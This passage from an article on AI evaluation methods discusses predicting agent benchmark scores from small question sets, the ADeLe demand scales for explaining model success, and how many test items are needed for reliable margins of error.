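Song and colleagues' method rates each candidate question by how closely models' results on it follow their results on the agent benchmark. Half of the method also favors questions that capture broad differences between models. The method then fits a formula that predicts a model's benchmark score from its answers to the chosen questions. Song and colleagues tested it on 14 models, leaving out one at a time. On average over four agent benchmarks, the predictions were off by 3.8 points and had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the true scores,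 at less than 1% of the cost of running the agents.

None of the four benchmarks involves controlling a computer through its screen. Song and colleagues' test was also easier than Guo and colleagues', because the training examples could include a model similar to the one left out. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was still included when Claude Opus 4.6 was left out. A small error can also be misleading if the models have similar scores. That seems to be true of many models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, where the error was only 2.1 points but the rank correlation was 0.67.

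SWE-bench Verified uses only text, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict it involve images, many of them visual puzzles or questions about web pages. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the strongest models most sharply, whereas nearly all the models can already handle basic coding questions. That is a sensible way to choose questions for prediction, but it doesn't show that a model needs practice with visual puzzles to fix bugs.

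PACE somewhat supports the idea of a general factor, since unrelated questions could hardly predict bug fixing unless they shared something with it. It also gives reason for caution about Sphinx and similar benchmarks, because a high correlation between a capability score and success doesn't show that agents use that capability in the task.

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, April 2026) presents ADeLe, a method that is meant to both predict and explain models' success. It rates the questions as well as the models. GPT-4o judged how much each of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. The scales run from 0 to a top category of 5 and above. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success,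 counting only questions that don't demand more on any other scale.

Comparing a model's ability with the level a test demands can explain results that look contradictory. One DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on the mathematics test GSM8K but 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both supposedly measure mathematical reasoning. The model's quantitative reasoning ability was 4.5, which is well above the level 2 demanded by a typical GSM8K question but within the range of around 4 to 5 demanded by OlymMATH Hard.

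The demand ratings also help predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. The usual measure is the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. In the study's 2025 preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, this measure averaged 0.84 across 15 models on familiar kinds of task, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on entirely new benchmarks.

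A model's ability scores in ADeLe don't depend on which other models are compared with it, which avoids one criticism of factor analysis. But six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set, so many of the others may help describe a question without adding much to the prediction. The questions are also text-only, and few resemble an agent's work.

Rating the tasks would still help with agents. The Sphinx calculation assumed that every click was equally hard and that every task needed the same mixture of skills. An evaluator could instead record the size of the smallest target in each task, the number of applications the task uses and how much the agent has to remember. If a model with poor grounding failed mainly on tasks with small targets, that would be better evidence of a grounding problem than a low average score and a low success rate.

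### How many test items are enough

The margin of error for a score p on n independent items is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPT-4o's grounding score of 87.5% on 457 items therefore has a margin of about 3 points either way. The error grows when a task needs several clicks in a row. The Sphinx calculation would give a predicted success rate of 23% if GPT-4o's true score were 84.5%, and 33% if it were 90.5%.

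A model with a perfect score on n items could still have a true error rate as high as about 3/n, the highest rate that would produce a perfect score at least 5% of the time. GPT-4o made no format errors on Sphinx's 141 short prompts, so its true rate could be as high as about 2%. At that rate, it would produce at least one malformed action in about 12% of tasks of average length.

| Items | Margin at a score of 50% | Margin at a score of 90% | Error rate still possible after a perfect score |
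|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.9 points | 8.3 points | 5.8% |
| 100 | 9.8 points | 5.9 points | 3.0% |
| 250 | 6.2 points | 3.7 points | 1.2% |
| 500 | 4.4 points | 2.6 points | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 points | 1.9 points | 0.3% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. Comparing two models takes even more items, because both scores contain error. An evaluator needs about 800 items per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between scores around 85%. Giving both models the same items and comparing their answers item by item usually reduces that number.

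The formula also assumes that the items are independent, and many aren't. Sphinx's 1,434 planning items come from only 244 tasks, so a model that misunderstands one task may get several items wrong for the same reason. It is safer to count each task as one observation, which gives GPT-4o's whole-task planning score of 57.8% a margin of error of about 6 points.

Adding test items doesn't help when a study has too few models. In Guo and colleagues' study, the rank correlation between results and predictions from benchmark scores was 0.42. With only 15 models, the true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.8, and even that range is too narrow because some of the models are related and come from the same developers.
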